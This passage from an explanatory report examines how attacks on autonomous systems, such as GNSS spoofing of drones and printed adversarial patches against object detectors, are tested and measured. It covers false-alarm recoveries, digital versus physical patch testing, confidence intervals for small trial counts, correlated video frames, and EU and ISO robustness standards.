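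Other studies report only the error that remains after recovery. In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026), this error was 0.39 metres for a simulated swarm of eight drones whose GPS positions had drifted by 10.1 metres. Whether 0.39 metres is good enough depends on how closely the drones fly together.

### Needless recoveries

A false alarm can trigger a recovery when there is no attack. To measure this, Dash and colleagues flew a simulated drone on 20 attack-free missions for each method, in a 15 km/h wind. DeLorean started a needless recovery in 5% of missions, and three simpler ways of identifying falsified sensors did so in 15% to 20%. These recoveries delayed missions by about 1% with DeLorean and by more than 10% with the others.

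*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) states that switching to a separate, predesigned controller after an alarm can be overly conservative. Its method continually estimates which sensors are compromised and disables only those, which should also make a false alarm less disruptive.

Because attacks are rare, needless recoveries can outnumber real ones and cancel out their benefit. Suppose an operator flies 1,000 missions, 10 of them under attack, and recovery saves 8 of the 10 drones that would otherwise crash, but 4% of needless recoveries end in a crash. If the system starts a needless recovery in 20% of normal missions, the 198 needless recoveries cause about 8 crashes, as many as the defence prevents. At 5%, about 50 needless recoveries cause about 2 crashes, for a net gain of about 6 drones.

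## How the test setting and the number of trials change the result

The same attack can succeed in one kind of test and fail in another. Chance also affects the result, especially when researchers can run only a few trials.

### Where researchers test

| Setting | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | How often a model misreads thousands of stored inputs, in a test that anyone can repeat exactly | What happens after the system reacts |
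| Simulator | Collisions and spills in a closed loop, at any chosen speed or weather | Whether real sensors would record what the simulator draws |
| Hardware in the loop (real control computers connected to a simulated process) | Delays and faults in the real computers | The effect of real light, roads or water |
| Test track or physical testbed | Whether an attack survives printing, real light and real sensors | Rare failures, or conditions too dangerous to stage |
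| Commercial product | Whether the product on sale is vulnerable | Why an attack failed, or whether the next software update will change the result |

In a review of 237 papers, Lopez Pellicer and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses of autonomous systems rarely show up in tests that are static, purely digital or limited to perception. But testing with real equipment is not always better, because a simulator can crash a car a thousand times while a test track may allow only ten careful runs.

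### Digital and printed patches

Many researchers test a patch by pasting it digitally into photographs instead of printing it. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compared the two methods. Pasted patches lowered the average confidence of object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66, but printed ones lowered it only to 0.90. Printing changed 99.34% of the patch's pixels on average, although this figure counts a barely visible colour change the same as a large one.

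Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, show where the pasting method goes wrong. They attached printed patches to seven objects, including three road signs and a laptop, and photographed them from many positions. They then tried to predict the results in two ways. The first was to rotate and scale a digital patch and paste it onto an image of the scene. The second was to add the patch to a 3D reconstruction of the scene. The table shows how often an image classifier gave the answer the attacker wanted, for some of the positions and overall:

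| Distance and viewing angle | Real photographs | Pasted patch | 3D reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m, over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0% |
| 1–3 m, over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m, under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| Over 3 m, 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All positions | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The pasted patch overestimates success by only six points overall, but its error is 60 points for close views from the side. The 3D reconstruction is within a point of the real result overall, but it overestimates success by 15 to 17 points beyond 3 metres, so Yuan and Zhang base their main conclusions on shorter distances. A car at 25 mph has to detect a STOP sign from at least 10 metres away to brake in time, and the reconstruction is least reliable at those distances.

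The "consistency" of each prediction is 1 minus the difference between the predicted and real success rates. The reconstruction scores 99.3% overall. A simulator that predicted a success rate of 45.3% for every position would score almost 100% without showing where the patch works. Consistency also doesn't require the real and simulated results to agree on individual images. If a patch fools the model in 45 of 100 photographs, and its simulated version does so in 45 different ones, consistency is 100% but the results agree on only the other ten.

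Printing the patches can also change how defences rank. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences on 540 photographs of 30 kinds of printed patch. PAD, a defence that did well in digital tests, did worse than many others on these photographs because it often misclassified people as patches and removed them from the image.

### Distance, angle and light

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, studied printed patterns on vehicle roofs that are meant to fool a drone's camera. In their simulations, success against one model depended heavily on the camera's position:

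| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Camera within 10° of directly overhead | 28.9% |
| Camera 60° to 70° from overhead | 0% |
| Height of 19–30 m, near overhead | 69.1% |
| Height of 50–63 m, near overhead | 3.6% |
| Morning light | 17.4% |
| Evening light | 10.8% |

A single success rate for this attack would depend mostly on the mix of heights and angles in the test. Tests flown only below 30 metres would give a success rate almost 20 times as high as tests flown only above 50 metres.

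Attacks also weakened with distance in other studies. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, the detector's average precision under attack rose from 60% to 85% as the distance increased to 9 metres, and brighter light also weakened the attack. The effect of angle is less consistent. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports that printed traffic-sign patches succeeded nearly 80% of the time when the attacker knew the model, with similar rates across viewing angles. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) found erratic results, with large spikes at some distances, and suggests that ambient light and losses in the camera may be partly responsible.

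Some of these spikes could be due to chance. The study of defences used 540 photographs, or 18 for each kind of patch, spread over three distances, five light levels and a range of angles. That may be enough to show an overall trend, but not to measure how well one patch works under one set of conditions.

### What a few trials can show

If an attack fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be well above zero. A 95% exact interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For an attack with no successes in n independent trials, the upper limit is the rate p at which such a result would have a probability of only 2.5%:

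(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

With ten trials, this is 1 − 0.025^0.1, or 31%. If all n trials succeed, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/n).

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 0–71% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 29–100% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–31% |
| 0 of 30 | 0% | 0–12% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 56–94% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 40–60% |
| 0 of 300 | 0% | 0–1.2% |

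The 2023 STOP-sign study used ten runs per combination of conditions, so a combination with no violations could have a true violation rate of up to 31%. The tests on commercial cars used three runs per combination, so an attack that succeeded in all three could have a true success rate as low as 29%, and one that failed in all three could have a rate as high as 71%.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) ran 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle, which is a lot for a physical test. But if a patch succeeded in 16 of 20 trials at one distance and 12 of 20 at another, the difference could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need about 390 independent trials per condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing true success rates of 50% and 60%.

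Shrestha and colleagues handle this uncertainty unusually well. They printed one of their roof patterns, put it on two toy vehicles and took pairs of photographs, with and without the pattern. In the 21 pairs taken at simulated heights within the range of interest, the attack never succeeded. They calculate an upper limit of 13.3% on the success rate and point out that the 12.1% rate from their simulation falls below it, rather than concluding that printing defeats the attack. Their limit is one-sided, with the whole 5% chance of error on one side. The two-sided limit, as in the table above, would be 16.1%.

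The physical test was probably too small to detect the attack, even if printing did not change its success rate. The test ran an object detector on the photographs, and in the simulation the attack succeeded only 2.9% to 6.8% of the time across four such detectors. If the true success rate were 5%, 21 independent trials would have a 34% chance of producing no successes.

### Frames are not independent trials

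The 21 pairs of photographs came from seven poses of the vehicles. If every photograph of a pose gives the same result, the test has seven independent trials instead of 21, and the one-sided limit rises from 13.3% to 35%.

Video makes the problem worse. If a car films a STOP sign for ten seconds at 30 frames a second, it records 300 frames of the same sign, in the same light and with the same camera. A rough correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per drive and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames from the same drive. For ten drives of 100 frames each with a correlation of 0.5:

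1,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.5) = 19.8

The thousand frames contain about as much information as 20 independent ones. If the attack fools half of the frames, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points, not the 3 points it would be with 1,000 independent frames.

Shrestha and colleagues avoid this mistake in their simulation by calculating uncertainty across vehicles instead of images. They repeatedly draw vehicles from the test set at random, with replacement, and recalculate the success rate each time. The lowest range of heights had the most images, 680, but also the widest interval, because the three test vehicles gave different results, and more images of the same vehicles would not have narrowed the interval.

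Running a deterministic simulator 100 times with the same starting conditions and random numbers gives no more information than running it once, because every run produces the same result.

### Choosing the best patch or scene

Suppose researchers make ten patches, each with a true success rate of 30%, and test each one ten times. If they report only the patch that did best, there is an 80% chance that its measured success rate will be at least 50%, even though all ten are equally good.

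Sometimes the patches themselves differ. Shrestha and colleagues optimised patterns using three random sets of colours with the same number of inks and similar lightness and colour strength. Success rates ranged from 3.5% to 13.6%, so the method could look almost four times as effective depending on which set was reported.

Selecting the best patch is reasonable because a real attacker can do the same, but its success should be measured in new trials, separate from those used to select it. An attacker may also be able to choose a junction where the patch works well, but the success rate there is little evidence of the danger at other junctions.

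Another check is to replace the attack with a control, an ordinary object of the same size. In the roof-pattern study, the control alone accounted for between half and nine tenths of the attack's success rate against detectors. For the detector FCOS, the attack succeeded 5.3% of the time and the control 4.9%, so the design of the attack pattern contributed almost nothing.

### Repeating someone else's test

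Shen and colleagues argue that system-level results for self-driving cars can be compared only if the tests use the same scenarios and the metrics are calculated the same way. They also found that many papers from the security community did not release their code. Without the code, other researchers often have to guess the settings, and may then measure a version of the attack that differs from the original.

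Errors in attack code can also make a model look safe. One of the attacks by Shrestha and colleagues succeeded 0.5% of the time against the UPerNet-Swin-T model, about the same as an unoptimised pattern. After they corrected the optimisation method, the attack succeeded 5.9% of the time.

Shared testbeds and scenarios would remove some of these differences. *Cybersecurity Testing and Attack Propagation Analysis of Autonomous Driving Software* (Roberts, 2025) presents a test range for self-driving shuttles, a formal language for security tests on autonomous vehicles and an open platform for their data. But if everyone tests on the same few roads, designers may produce defences that work only there, so some scenarios should be kept secret until the final test.

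### What laws and standards require

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with measures against attacks such as adversarial examples. Providers must declare their system's accuracy and the metrics they used to measure it. The article doesn't prescribe a metric or set a minimum score.

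The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements in July, partly because the technical standards were late. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include safety components in the water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

Article 15 won't apply directly to cars, which belong to a group of products with their own safety laws. The July regulation moved machinery, including many industrial robots, into the same group. The Commission has to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

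The Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, harmonised standards can give a "presumption of conformity", meaning that a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirement it covers. The relevant standards are still drafts:

- The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, went out for comment on 7 May 2026, according to iTeh's *prEN 18282* catalogue entry, which marks it as not harmonised. The description from the German standards body DIN promises "objective criteria" for judging whether a protective measure is adequate, but gives no metric or threshold.
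- The Serbian standards body ISS lists an accuracy and robustness draft, prEN 18229-2, whose comment period closed in January 2026. The Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité now lists that number as a draft on transparency, so the series seems to have changed.

One related standard, EN 18286, has been in force since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, but it covers companies' quality management, not the robustness of their models. To speed up the remaining work, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows drafts to skip the final vote if the consultation is positive. Comments from the consultation then can't be addressed until the next version, so known weaknesses could remain in the first.

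In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) identify shortcomings in Article 15 and hope to inform the benchmarks and measurement methods that the article provides for.

International standards also leave the choice open. UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity risks and test their protective measures, and ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to organise that work, but neither sets a maximum attack success rate. The ISO/IEC 24029 series describes statistical, empirical and formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, but doesn't set a general pass mark.

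A single pass mark wouldn't suit both cars and water plants, but a standard could still require everyone to report the same basic facts.

### What a result should state

- the system, its software version and the test setting
- the threat model, including any limit on the perturbation
- what counts as a success and what counts as one trial
- the number of successes and independent trials, with an interval
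- separate results for each distance, angle, light level and speed
- results with no attack and with an ordinary object of the same size
- how many patches, scenes and runs the researchers tried, and how they chose the ones they report
- where to find the code, the scenarios and the raw results
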